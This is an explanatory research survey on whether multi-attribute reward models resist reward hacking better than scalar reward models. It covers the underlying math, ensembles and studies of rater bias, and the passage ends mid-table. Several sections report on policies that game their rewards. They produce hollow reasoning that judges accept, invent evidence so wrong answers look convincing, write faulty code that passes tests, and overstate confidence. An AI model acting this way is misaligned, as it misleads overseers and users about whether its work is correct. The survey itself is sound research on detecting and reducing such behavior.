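# Whether multi-attribute reward models resist reward hacking better than scalar reward models

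## Reward models, attribute scores and reward hacking

A reward model is a neural network that scores a language model's response to a prompt. Developers use these scores to train language models on qualities that no simple program can check, such as whether an explanation is helpful. They collect human judgments of sample responses, fit the reward model to those judgments, and adjust the language model, called the policy, so that its responses score higher. Because the score is only an estimate of quality, training can raise it in ways that make the responses worse, which researchers call reward hacking.

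Most reward models are scalar, meaning they return one overall score. A multi-attribute reward model returns a separate score for each of several named qualities, such as correctness, coherence and verbosity. Some researchers expect multi-attribute models to be harder to hack, because a response has to score well on several qualities at once. Testing this requires knowing how the scores are produced, how developers combine them, and what happens when a policy is trained on the result.

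### One score from pairwise choices

The usual training data for a scalar model are comparisons. An annotator sees two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one, which is often much easier than writing an ideal answer from scratch, as Liu, Shi and Sun note in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026). The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, turns these choices into scores. It makes the probability that response A beats response B depend only on the gap between their scores:

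P(A beats B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), with σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

Here x is the prompt and r is the reward model's score. Equal scores give a probability of one half, and a lead of two points gives 88%. Training minimizes the average, over all comparisons, of

loss = −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected))

The loss is about 0.13 when the chosen response scores two points above the rejected one and about 2.13 when it scores two points below. Developers usually build the scorer by replacing a pretrained language model's final output layer with a head, a small layer that turns the model's internal features into one number.

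This loss depends only on the differences between scores for the same prompt, so adding a constant to all of a prompt's scores does not change it. A response that scores 4 on one prompt is therefore not necessarily better than one that scores 2 on another.

### Several scores from ratings

Multi-attribute models usually learn from ratings. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2*, describe a public dataset from the chip company NVIDIA with 10,681 prompts and two responses to each. At least three annotators rated every response from 0 to 4 on five attributes: helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. The team then trained reward models with five outputs, one per attribute, on a squared-error loss. For K attributes, training minimizes the average of

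loss = (R₁ − r₁)² + (R₂ − r₂)² + … + (R_K − r_K)²

where each R is the model's predicted rating and each r is the annotators' rating. Since the targets sit on a fixed scale, scores for different prompts become comparable, which Bradley-Terry scores are not.

The five ratings differ in reliability and are not independent of one another. Annotator agreement, where 1 is perfect, was 0.79 for helpfulness and correctness but only 0.43 for coherence and complexity. Helpfulness and correctness correlate at 0.943, so their two heads learn from nearly the same labels and may share errors. Verbosity is almost uncorrelated with helpfulness, at 0.06.

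An optimizer needs a single number to maximize, so someone must choose an aggregation rule. The common choice is a weighted sum. Wang, Dong and colleagues used

reward = 0.65 × helpfulness + 0.8 × correctness + 0.45 × coherence

and gave complexity and verbosity no weight at all. A response with scores of 3, 2 and 4 earns 5.35 out of a possible 7.6. The team picked these weights because they best separated good from bad responses on RewardBench, a benchmark of response pairs. Pairwise choices thus came back in through the weights, even though the heads had learned from ratings.

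Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) argue in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* that fixed weights are too rigid, because safety should count heavily for a prompt that invites unsafe answers but not for a mathematics problem. They also point out that pairwise labels discard information, since a pair rated 1 and 5 gets the same label as a pair rated 2 and 3. Their model, ArmoRM (Absolute-Rating Multi-Objective Reward Model), predicts scores for 19 attributes drawn from eight datasets. A small "gating" network sets the weights based on the prompt, and the weights are never negative and add up to one. Most of the 19 scores rose with verbosity, so the team subtracted a multiple of the verbosity score from each score before summing. They chose each multiple so that the adjusted score had zero correlation with the verbosity score on a reference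 dataset.

ArmoRM scored 89.0 on RewardBench, against 83.6 for the scalar model that supplied its frozen backbone. RewardBench measures how well a model ranks a fixed set of responses, so this result does not show what happens when a policy searches for new responses that score well. The gain also cannot be credited entirely to attribute labels, because only ArmoRM's linear scoring layer was trained on ratings. The backbone came from a Bradley-Terry model, and the gating network learned its weights from ten pairwise datasets.

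### Optimizing against a score

Best-of-n sampling is the simplest way to use a reward model, and it leaves the policy's weights alone. The policy writes n responses to a prompt, and the system keeps the one with the highest score. A larger n means more pressure on the score. Researchers measure how far this moves the output from the original policy with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two policies produce identical distributions of responses and grows as they part. The usual formula for best-of-n, with natural logarithms, is

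KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

which gives about 1.4 for n = 10 and about 5 for n = 405. In *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (2024), Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues proved that this is an upper bound and not, as earlier papers had assumed, the exact value. It is nearly exact when every individual response is so improbable that the n samples rarely repeat, which is usually true of long free-form answers. With only two equally likely responses, the true divergence never exceeds 0.69, however large n becomes.

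Proximal policy optimization (PPO) changes the policy itself. It samples responses, scores them, and compares each score with the prediction of a second network, the value function. Responses that beat the prediction become more probable, and a clipping rule limits how much any one update can change the probabilities. Developers normally add a penalty for drifting away from a reference policy, usually the model as it stood before reinforcement learning:

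maximize: average reward − λ × KL(policy, reference policy)

The coefficient λ sets the penalty for drift. Wang, Dong and colleagues ran PPO on their weighted sum for 64 steps. The policy's score on MT-Bench, a conversation benchmark, rose from 7.96 to 8.13. Its score on TruthfulQA, which they used to measure correctness, fell from 0.603 to 0.563, even though correctness had the largest weight in the sum. The team suspected that the training prompts contained too few multiple-choice questions, the format TruthfulQA uses. The drop is therefore a reason for caution about the method, but it doesn't prove reward hacking.

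Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which Shao, Wang and colleagues introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), drops the value function. For each prompt it samples a group of responses, 64 in their experiments, and standardizes the rewards within the group:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Training makes responses with a positive advantage more probable and the rest less probable. Standardizing the rewards removes both their level and their spread. In a group of two, rewards of 0.50 and 0.51 produce the same advantages as 0.10 and 0.90, so a tiny and possibly meaningless difference can cause as strong an update as a large one.

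With several attributes, the order in which developers add and standardize the scores also matters. If they add the scores before standardizing, responses with different strengths but equal totals receive identical advantages. *GDPO* (2026) proposes standardizing each reward separately within the group and then adding the results, which preserves more of these distinctions. However, an attribute on which the group's responses barely differ can then influence training as much as one on which they differ widely.

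### What counts as reward hacking

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) gave the first formal definition of reward hacking in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. They compare a true reward with a proxy reward, which is the one used for optimization. The pair is hackable if switching from one policy to another can raise the average proxy reward while lowering the average true reward.

Their example is a cleaning robot whose owner values three rooms equally. Suppose the proxy rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom but not the kitchen. No change in the robot's behavior that raises the proxy reward can lower the true reward, so the pair is unhackable. If the proxy rewards cleaning only the attic, then cleaning the attic scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms, though it is worth half as much to the owner. A proxy can sometimes omit things the owner values without harm, but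 it is hard to know in advance when.

The main theorem is that, across all stochastic policies, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is constant. Useful unhackable proxies do exist over a finite set of policies, a result that *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) restates with a small correction. A weighted sum of attribute scores is still one reward function, so the theorem applies to it, and splitting quality into attributes cannot rule out hacking. It might still make hacking rarer, slower or easier to notice, because the theorem is about whether hacking is possible, not whether training will lead to it.

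*Correlated Proxies* (2024) later defined reward hacking as occurring when the policy optimized for the proxy ends up with less true reward than the policy it started from. By that definition, a policy has not hacked its reward if its true reward rises, peaks and then falls halfway back to its starting level. Language-model experiments often look for the decline after the peak, which researchers call overoptimization.

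### The gold-score experiment

Measuring overoptimization with human judges is expensive because it takes many judgments at many points in training. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the humans with a 6-billion-parameter reward model, whose scores they treated as the truth. This "gold" model labeled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the one it scored higher as preferred. They trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90% of these labels and kept the rest for validation. They then optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy and tracked the gold score.

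The proxy score kept climbing. The gold score rose, peaked and fell. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and counting the gold score from zero at that point, the team fitted two curves:

best-of-n: gold score = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d × (α − β × log d)

The coefficient α measures the early gain and β the rate at which it decays. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at d = α/β. The reinforcement-learning curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1). Larger proxy reward models had a smaller β, so the gold score peaked after more optimization. The team chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it still fit when they tested it up to n = 60,000.

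Gao and colleagues also found that proxy reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. Reinforcement learning needed far more KL than best-of-n to make the same progress, so equal KL does not mean equal optimization when the optimizers differ. A KL penalty behaved like early stopping and did not improve the gold score attainable at a given KL, although the team cautioned that this result might depend on their training settings.

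The experiment's gold standard is another reward model, so it can't detect gaps between that model and what people actually want, including errors that the gold and proxy models share. It also tested only scalar models. Researchers have since reused the design with newer models. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias used a 70-billion-parameter gold model to label data for proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and fitted a new scaling law that accounts for 97 to 99% of the variation.

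### Criteria written for each prompt

HelpSteer2 applies the same five attributes to every prompt. Rubric rewards let the attributes change with the question. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, had a language model write 7 to 20 criteria for each medical or scientific prompt, with a reference answer as a guide. A second language model, the judge, then checks a response against each criterion and returns 1 or 0. The reward is the weighted share of criteria that the response meets:

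reward = (sum of the weights of the criteria met) / (sum of all weights)

Gunjal and colleagues gave "essential" criteria a weight of 1.0, "important" ones 0.7, "optional" ones 0.3 and "pitfalls" to avoid 0.9. On a rubric with two essential items, one important and one optional, a response that misses one essential item and meets the rest scores 0.67. Other rubrics put negative weights on faults. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead gives credit for avoiding them and keeps the total between 0 and 1. Gunjal and colleagues also tried giving the judge the whole rubric and asking for one overall rating, which leaves the judge to combine the criteria. Either way, the policy trains on one number, and long rubrics raise the same question as five fixed heads while giving the judge many more chances to err.

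### Three claims and a fair test

The case for multi-attribute reward models combines three claims, any of which could be true without the others. The first is that training on attribute labels produces a more robust scorer, which could hold even if developers later used only its overall score. The second is that a combination of attribute scores is a safer training target than a single learned score. The third is that separate scores make hacking easier to detect, which would be useful even if they did nothing to prevent it. ArmoRM's benchmark result is relevant to the first claim at most.

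To isolate any benefit of multiple heads, a comparison has to use the same training data, model size, optimizer and optimization pressure for both reward models. A model trained on extra ratings may win because of the added information rather than its heads, and larger proxies resist optimization better. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, come close to this design. They built every reward model on the same 2-billion-parameter base, used one policy model throughout, varied n from 1 to 405, and judged the selected responses with a separate 7-billion-parameter gold model. For their own joint model, they kept only the attribute-labeled examples that also appeared in the pairwise data. The ratings on those examples still add information, so a win for that model would be clearer evidence for attribute labels than for multiple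 heads.

The gold score must also be independent of the scores under test. If it came from the same ratings as the attribute heads, it would tend to have the same errors, and a policy that exploited those errors would appear to have improved.

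## Why several scores could be harder to game, and when they are not

Separate attribute scores could be harder to game because a trick that raises one score may not raise the others. Suppose a reward model overrates responses that cite many sources, and the policy learns to invent citations. If the model gives a single score, the full error goes into the reward, but if the reward combines separate scores for correctness, coherence and helpfulness, the invented citations might inflate only the correctness score and so only part of the reward. To get the full benefit, the policy would have to find responses that the model overrates on all three attributes, and those ought to be rarer.

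*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) gives a more general reason to expect this. Its Proxy Compression Hypothesis attributes reward hacking to compressing many human values into a simple score and then optimizing hard against it. Compression gives the same score to very different responses, such as a valid proof and a fabricated argument that looks like one. Optimization then favors whichever is easier to produce. Blind spots can also persist because the policy and the evaluator adapt to each other during training.

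Separate attribute scores lose less information than a single overall score. A proof and a fabrication might tie on overall quality and still differ on correctness. But the policy trains on one number, so the scores have to be combined, and if they are added, a high coherence score can offset a low correctness score. The hypothesis gives a reason to expect some benefit from extra scores, but no estimate of how large it would be.

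### When several heads amount to one

The features that a head reads are a long list of numbers, 4,096 of them in the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaMA. A linear head multiplies each one by a learned weight and adds up the results. Liu and colleagues write this as

r(x, y) = η · φ(x, y)

where φ is the list of features and η is the head's list of weights. Now suppose that K such heads share the same features, and a developer combines their scores with fixed weights w₁ to w_K:

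reward = w₁(η₁ · φ) + … + w_K(η_K · φ) = (w₁η₁ + … + w_Kη_K) · φ

The expression in the last pair of parentheses is another list of weights, one per feature, so the combined reward is a single linear head. For example, if a helpfulness head computes 2a + b and a correctness head computes a + 3b, where a and b are features, their average is 1.5a + 2b, which one head could compute directly.

When a reward model's outputs are linear layers on one backbone, a fixed-weight sum of them, such as the HelpSteer2 reward, is equivalent to a single linear head that gives every response the same score. Best-of-n then selects the same responses, and PPO and GRPO receive the same rewards, so any exploit that works against the single head also works against the sum. Any advantage of using several scores has to come from how the heads were trained, from combining them differently, or from examining the scores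 separately.

Training on attribute labels may change the reward model's features. If the rating losses update the backbone as well as the heads, the model may come to represent factual errors more clearly than it would after training on pairwise choices alone. Joint training of scalar and attribute heads relies on this effect. ArmoRM's attribute layer could not rely on it, because Wang, Xiong and colleagues kept the backbone frozen.

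With frozen features, separate heads may not learn anything a single head wouldn't. Least-squares predictions are linear in the labels, so if every response in the dataset has every rating, a weighted sum of K heads' predictions equals the prediction of one head fitted to the same weighted sum of the ratings. This equivalence doesn't hold for ArmoRM because its heads learned from different datasets.

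Because ArmoRM's weights vary with the prompt, *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying the internals of reward models, approximates the model with the plain average of its 19 heads in some analyses and keeps the heads separate in others. For any one prompt, however, the weights are fixed, so the 19 heads and the verbosity correction, which is also linear, combine into a single linear head. Best-of-n and GRPO compare responses to the same prompt, so the responses they compare are still scored by one linear head. Varying the weights can stop a trick from working equally well on every prompt, but it does not require a response to score well on several heads at once.

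A nonlinear rule, such as taking the lowest score, breaks the equivalence within a prompt too. Developers can also keep the sum and inspect the scores before adding them. If correctness falls by one point while coherence rises by one, an equally weighted total stays the same, but the separate scores show the change.

### Which errors an average removes

Combining heads can still reduce error if the heads make different mistakes. The equivalence does not rule this out, since the average may be a single head that is more accurate than any of its parts. Suppose each of K heads has an error with variance σ², and every pair of errors has correlation ρ. The variance of the average error is the sum of K variances and K(K − 1) covariances, divided by K²:

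variance = [Kσ² + K(K − 1)ρσ²] / K² = σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/K)

With four heads and independent errors, this is 0.25σ². At a correlation of 0.8 it is 0.85σ², and more heads barely help:

| Number of heads | Variance at ρ = 0 | Variance at ρ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | σ² | σ² |
| 4 | 0.25σ² | 0.85σ² |
| 19 | 0.05σ² | 0.81σ² |
| Unlimited | 0 | 0.80σ² |

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, restate this as an effective number of independent judges, K/(1 + (K − 1)ρ). Four heads with a correlation of 0.8 are equivalent to 1.18 independent ones. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) derives a similar limit on accuracy. In its simple model, a scorer whose typical error is as large as the signal is right 84% of the time. Four such scorers with independent errors are right 98% of the time. If their errors have a correlation of 0.8, accuracy never exceeds 87%, however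 many scorers are used.

In these formulas, ρ is the correlation between the heads' errors, not their scores. Two perfect heads for helpfulness and correctness would have no errors, but their scores would still be highly correlated because helpful responses are usually correct. The correlations that researchers have measured between heads' scores are therefore only indirect evidence about ρ.

A trick that raises one of K heads by δ raises the average by δ/K, while a trick that raises every head by δ raises the average by the full δ, however many heads there are. With four heads, a trick worth two points on one head adds half a point to the average, and a trick worth two points on every head adds two. If the weights are unequal, the effect also depends on which heads the trick raises. The HelpSteer2 weights add up to 1.9, so a trick that works only on correctness, which has a weight of 0.8,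 earns 42% of what it would earn by working equally on all three heads.

Even the reduced gain can make the trick worthwhile if it doesn't lower the other scores. GRPO can also undo the reduction, because standardizing the rewards cancels the factor of 1/K when a group's responses differ only in their use of the trick.

Search makes these errors more important because it favors responses that the reward model overrates. For best-of-n, Afrin and Shihab proved that the average overstatement of the winner's quality is at most

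√(2v log n)

where v is the variance of the combined error. The bound leaves out errors that affect every response to a prompt equally, and it assumes that large errors are no more common than under a normal distribution. At n = 405, the ceiling is about 3.5σ for one head, 1.7σ for four heads with independent errors, and 3.2σ for four heads with a correlation of 0.8.

### Qualities missing from the reward

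Even error-free heads can reward bad responses if no head scores an important attribute. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, modeled this problem with a person and a robot. The person cares about L attributes of the world, but the robot's reward depends on only J of them, with J smaller than L. More of any attribute is better for the person but uses more of a limited resource. Each attribute has a lowest possible value. The robot measures the rewarded attributes perfectly and eventually maximizes its reward.

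If this process settles on a final state, every omitted attribute ends up at its lowest possible value. If one were any higher, the robot could lower it, spend the freed resources on a rewarded attribute, and earn a higher reward.

"Consequences of Misaligned AI" gives the example of a content recommendation system with four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The person values the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. If no attribute can fall below zero, the best total is 20, with each attribute at 5. A system that maximizes only revenue and engagement quality raises both to about 7.1 and drives the other two to zero, for a total of 14.1. If diversity and well-being were high at the start, the total could easily end up lower than it began.

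Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem gives a condition under which optimizing any incomplete reward eventually pushes utility below any given level, provided that an omitted attribute can fall far enough. The condition is that, for every level of utility, the set of feasible states at least that good is compact. Roughly, this means that going far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either infeasible or worse than that level. The condition is necessary as well as sufficient.

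Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, objects that the theorem's result depends heavily on its proviso. In one example, a person values the sum of two attributes, x and y, neither of which can fall below zero, and the reward counts only x. Full optimization ends at x = 4.25 and y = 0, which is worse than starting with both at 3 but better than starting with both at 2. The floor on y limits the damage. Neth also points out that the compactness condition excludes any utility function with a worst possible value, even though incomplete rewards can do harm in those cases too.

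He proposes a different condition, Actual Balance, which holds if some omitted attribute starts above its minimum and every state that minimizes it is worse than the starting state. Fully optimizing the incomplete reward must then leave the person worse off. This version suits attribute ratings better, because a scale from 0 to 4 has a minimum. For example, if the reward omits candor about uncertainty, the condition holds when the starting policy's responses show some candor and a response with none would be worse than them, however well it did on everything else.

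These results describe the endpoint of optimization and do not show how quickly the harm arrives. They also depend on trade-offs between attributes. Early in training, a policy with a length limit may be able to improve both detail and caveats, but eventually it has to choose between them. A KL penalty can stop the policy well before the endpoint, but it restricts change in general and does not protect any particular attribute.

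Adding a head for a missing quality can help a multi-attribute model, but such a model may still miss qualities that a scalar model captures. Annotators who choose the better of two responses can react to anything they notice, while a reward built only from correctness and coherence excludes everything else. A general helpfulness rating, like the one in HelpSteer2, recovers some of what those two scores leave out. Neither pairwise choices nor attribute ratings capture qualities that annotators cannot see.

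### What reward-model ensembles showed

Researchers have tested combined scores more directly with ensembles, groups of reward models that all estimate the same quantity, usually overall quality. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2024) repeated the gold-score experiment with five proxy models instead of one. The five were trained on the same data and differed only in the random starting weights of their heads and the order of the examples. The policy had 1.4 billion parameters and the gold model had 7 billion. In some runs, the team flipped 25% of the preference labels to imitate disagreement among human annotators.

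They compared three ways of combining the scores: the mean, the minimum, and the mean minus a multiple of the variance. Suppose four models give a bad response 2 points and the fifth mistakenly gives it 7. The mean is 3, the minimum is 2, and the mean minus half the variance is 1. A better response that earns 2.5 from every model would lose to the bad one under the mean but win under the other two rules. If all five models gave the bad response 7, the bad response would win under every rule.

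In best-of-n sampling with n up to 12,500 and proxies of 44 million parameters, taking the minimum score or penalizing variance led to no overoptimization. Taking the mean led to overoptimization when the labels were noisy. All three rules outperformed the average single model, by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones. With PPO, the minimum and the variance penalty reduced overoptimization, but preventing it also required a small KL penalty, with a coefficient of 0.01. A single model needed a coefficient of 0.2, which substantially lowered the final gold score.

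Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, reached a less favorable conclusion using human-labeled data. They pretrained five T5 models that differed only in random seed at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters. They then fine-tuned each model five times, which gave 25 reward models per task and size. This let them compare ensembles whose members shared a pretraining run with ensembles whose members did not.

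The 25 models had almost the same accuracy on held-out data, but optimizing against them gave different results. When used to select the best of 64 summaries, two of the largest models picked the same one 43% of the time if they shared pretraining and 26% if they did not. Ensembles of separately pretrained models also selected better summaries. A larger T5 reward model scored the average single model's selections above the starting policy's output on 85.3% of prompts. Averaging the scores of five models raised this to 87.3% with shared pretraining and 90% with separate pretraining.

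During reinforcement learning, the policy then learned tricks that raised its score from every member of the ensemble. On the helpfulness task, lists made up about 8% of the responses in the preference data, but about half of the policy's responses after training against the ensemble. Summaries doubled in length on one task, and became shorter and dropped numbers on another that rewarded factual consistency. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that the policy had moved far from the training data, to responses on which all the reward models made the same mistake.

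Penalizing disagreement among judges does not catch errors they all share. Afrin and Shihab proved this by showing that if a response's true quality rises by some amount and every judge's error falls by the same amount, the scores do not change. Identical scores can therefore come from a good response that the judges rate accurately or a bad one that they all overrate. Telling these apart takes outside evidence or further assumptions about the errors.

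### Later tests and the difference from attribute heads

*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that gains on a proxy reward carry over to the gold reward when the two are close on the starting model's responses. It also derives a rate at which averaging reward models brings the proxy closer to the gold reward. Averaging would not remove an error that all the models share.

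Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, tried a more varied group of evaluators. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on grade-school math problems from the GSM8K dataset, without giving it the answers. Four language models from different developers, including the policy itself, judged whether each solution was correct. The reward was the average logarithm of the probability that each assigned to "Yes". This rule is fairly strict, because three probabilities of 99% and one of 1% have a geometric mean of only 31%. Accuracy improved at first, then fell while the reward kept rising, much as it had with one evaluator. The policy had learned to produce empty patterns of reasoning that most of the evaluators accepted. In a separate test with one evaluator, showing that evaluator the correct answer on 1% of prompts largely prevented the drop in accuracy.

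Afrin and Shihab's own tests found modest gains from combining judges. In one test, four judges were equivalent to only about 1.5 independent judges. That figure may be too low, because noise in the reference model can't be distinguished from errors that all the judges share. In another, five judges scored 32 answers from a small model to each of 120 GSM8K problems. Picking the answer with the highest average score gave a correct answer 10% of the time, about 3 percentage points more often than using a single judge. None of the other ways they tried of combining the scores, including taking the minimum, clearly improved on the average.

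The ensemble design most similar to a multi-attribute model puts several linear heads on a shared backbone, which takes less compute than training separate models. *UMM-RM* (2025) cites a comparison in which ensembles built with LoRA, a method that trains small additions inside the network, resisted reward hacking better than linear-head ensembles. This is consistent with shared features leading to shared errors. Attribute heads usually share features too, but they learn from different labels, which could make their errors less alike, so ensemble results do not establish how much attribute heads help.

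The rules for combining ensemble scores do not transfer directly to attribute scores either. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) treats these rules as ways of handling uncertainty about a single reward. If two ensemble members give the same response 2 and 7, at least one of them is wrong. If a response scores 4 for correctness and 1 for coherence, both scores may be right, and a variance penalty would treat a real difference as uncertainty. Attribute ratings do have the practical advantage of a fixed scale. Pairwise scores include an arbitrary constant that can differ between models, so taking the minimum across models is meaningless unless developers correct for it, as Eisenstein and colleagues did with an extra term in the training loss. Even on a fixed scale, though, a 3 for coherence need not be worth as much as a 3 for correctness.

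## How a single attribute score is fooled

A correctness head learns to predict human correctness ratings. If the raters could not check a claim, they had to judge it by something else, such as how confidently the response stated it. The head can then learn to reward confident wording, and a policy trained on the head can learn to produce it. Researchers have found evidence for each step, but most of it concerns human raters and scalar reward models rather than attribute heads.

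### How tone affects ratings of factual accuracy

*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) tested whether confident wording hides factual errors from raters. Five language models wrote news summaries, product descriptions and how-to answers under instructions that the crowdworkers rating them could not see. One instruction asked for a cautious, uncertain tone, another for an authoritative, persuasive one, and two more for simple or complex language. The crowdworkers marked each response for factual errors and other faults, and the researchers checked 300 responses themselves to estimate the true error rates.

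The table gives the share of responses with a factual error, leaving out refusals to answer:

| Instruction | Crowdworkers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious tone | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Authoritative tone | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The researchers marked errors about twice as often in the authoritative responses as in the cautious ones, while the crowdworkers marked them less than a third as often. A head trained on the crowdworkers' marks would learn to rate the authoritative responses as the most accurate, although the researchers found them the least accurate.

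The 300 checked responses covered five conditions, so each of the researchers' rates is based on only about 60. The cautious responses also tended to be shorter and make fewer claims, which may be why they contained fewer errors. Complex language had no comparable effect on the crowdworkers' error rate.

The crowdworkers' instructions told them to look claims up on Wikipedia or Google, but their pay implies that they typically spent less than three minutes on a pair of responses.

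A separate group rated the responses' overall quality from 1 to 5, and these ratings also rose with perceived assertiveness (a correlation of 0.68). In another experiment, Hosking and colleagues estimated how much each of ten kinds of error lowered the overall rating, and factual errors lowered it much less than refusals to answer did. A single score can therefore hide factual failures, which supports collecting separate correctness ratings. But the crowdworkers in the tone experiment rated factual accuracy separately, and confident wording still misled them.

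### Why a head can learn tone even from accurate ratings

Biased ratings are one reason for a correctness head to reward confidence. A head can also learn to do so when every rating is right. Suppose that accuracy and confident wording have a correlation of 0.5 in the training data. The reward model's features capture the wording exactly but contain only a noisy estimate of accuracy, with half of its variance due to noise. If accuracy and confidence each have a variance of 1, the best linear prediction is

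predicted accuracy = 0.43 × noisy estimate + 0.29 × confidence

Confidence gets a positive weight because it supplies some of the information the noisy estimate lacks. If raters also add 0.3 points for each unit of confidence, its weight rises to 0.59.

A head that gives weight to confident wording predicts well as long as confident responses are more accurate on average. But a policy can make its wording more confident without improving its facts, which raises its score by 0.29 or 0.59 points per unit of confidence. More careful raters would remove only the part of the weight that comes from rater bias. Removing the rest requires a reward model that recognizes errors better.

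### Reward models that favor stated confidence

In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) took responses from RewardBench and added a line stating the writer's confidence on a scale from 0 to 10. They then compared how reward models scored two copies of the same response, one with a random confidence score from 7 to 10 and the other with a score from 0 to 3. All the models favored the high-confidence copies, for good and bad responses alike, though to different degrees. The bias was weaker when the prompt did not ask for a confidence score.

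ArmoRM was one of the models tested, so having 19 attribute heads did not prevent the bias. But the test compared only ArmoRM's combined scores, so it cannot show whether the bias came from the correctness head, other heads or many heads at once.

Leng and colleagues also showed what a policy can learn from this bias by training an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model with PPO against a scalar reward model. A quarter of the single-turn training prompts asked for a confidence score. They measured how often the model stated higher confidence in a correct answer than in a wrong one, where 0.5 means that confidence is uninformative. On SciQ, a set of science exam questions, which the model answered without written reasoning, this measure fell from 0.607 to 0.505. On TruthfulQA, the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy grew from 0.461 to 0.548.

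To correct the reward model, they fine-tuned it on copies of responses with high and low stated confidence:

loss = −log σ(r(chosen, high) − r(chosen, low)) − log σ(r(rejected, low) − r(rejected, high))

The first term trains the reward model to score the better response higher when it is paired with high confidence, and the second trains it to score the worse response higher when it is paired with low confidence. A policy trained against the corrected model scored 0.612 on the SciQ measure and had a gap of 0.399 on TruthfulQA.

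Their other method leaves the reward model alone. It deletes the confidence line, scores the remaining text, and adjusts that score r:

reward = r + 2 × (r − recent average) × (confidence − 0.5)

Confidence ranges from 0 to 1. A response that scores one point above the recent average gains 0.8 points for stating a confidence of 0.9, while one that scores a point below it loses 0.8. This adjustment reduced the TruthfulQA gap to 0.349. Both corrections depend on the confidence score being easy to find and change. A confident tone is harder to isolate because it is spread through the wording of the whole response.

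### Policies that become more convincing without becoming more accurate

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured how reward training affects human evaluators' judgments. In one task, a policy read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote programs. The team trained 7-billion-parameter models with PPO and hired 35 people, who had three minutes to judge each answer, and 10 students, who had ten minutes to judge each program. The researchers knew the right answers and had a full set of tests for the programs, so they could check the evaluators' verdicts.

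Training raised the share of outputs that evaluators accepted as correct by 6 to 14 percentage points, but actual correctness barely changed. A study that used these evaluators' approval as its gold score would have recorded an improvement. On questions that the policy got wrong both before and after training, evaluators accepted far more of the wrong outputs afterward:

| Task and training reward | Wrong outputs accepted before | After |
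|---|---|---|
| Questions, model of human correctness verdicts | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, model of general preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The reward model in the first row is close to a correctness head. It learned from people who judged answers and their supporting arguments without a time limit. Training against it made wrong answers more convincing by about as much as training against a general-preference reward model did. Labeling only correctness therefore gave no visible protection here, although the two reward models also differed in their training data.

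The trained policy invented more convincing evidence, kept its arguments consistent and made its logical errors harder to spot. Its faulty programs were harder to read and often passed every test the evaluators wrote. When Wen and colleagues trained policies on actual correctness, the policies became more accurate and their wrong outputs misled evaluators far less often. This suggests that the flawed rewards caused the problem, not PPO itself.

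These experiments, from 2023 and 2024, used policies much weaker than current models, so the percentages are not estimates for current systems. The findings about human raters may hold for longer, since people still have only a few minutes to check a long answer. Wen and colleagues asked evaluators only whether each output was correct, and left open whether evaluators who gave more detailed feedback would be harder to mislead.

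### How one cue reaches several heads

Confident wording can raise several attribute scores at once, which makes it a bigger problem than if it raised only the correctness score. The same annotator usually rates every attribute of a response, and people tend to let their overall impression affect how they judge separate qualities. Psychologists call this the halo effect. A response that sounds expert may therefore get higher marks for correctness, helpfulness and coherence.

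Hosking and colleagues found signs of this when they showed raters responses that a model had written for a different prompt. Such a response deserves a low mark for relevance, but the mismatch does not make it less accurate. The instructions told raters to judge factual accuracy regardless of the prompt, but they still marked the mismatched responses as less factual and more self-contradictory. They did not mark them down for repetition or formatting, which are easier to see. The halo effect may therefore be strongest for attributes that take the most work to check.

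The correlations in NVIDIA's rating data fit this pattern but do not prove it. The table shows how closely each attribute's human ratings track helpfulness in HelpSteer2 and in its predecessor, *HelpSteer* (2023):

| Attribute | HelpSteer | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.853 | 0.943 |
| Coherence | 0.635 | 0.498 |
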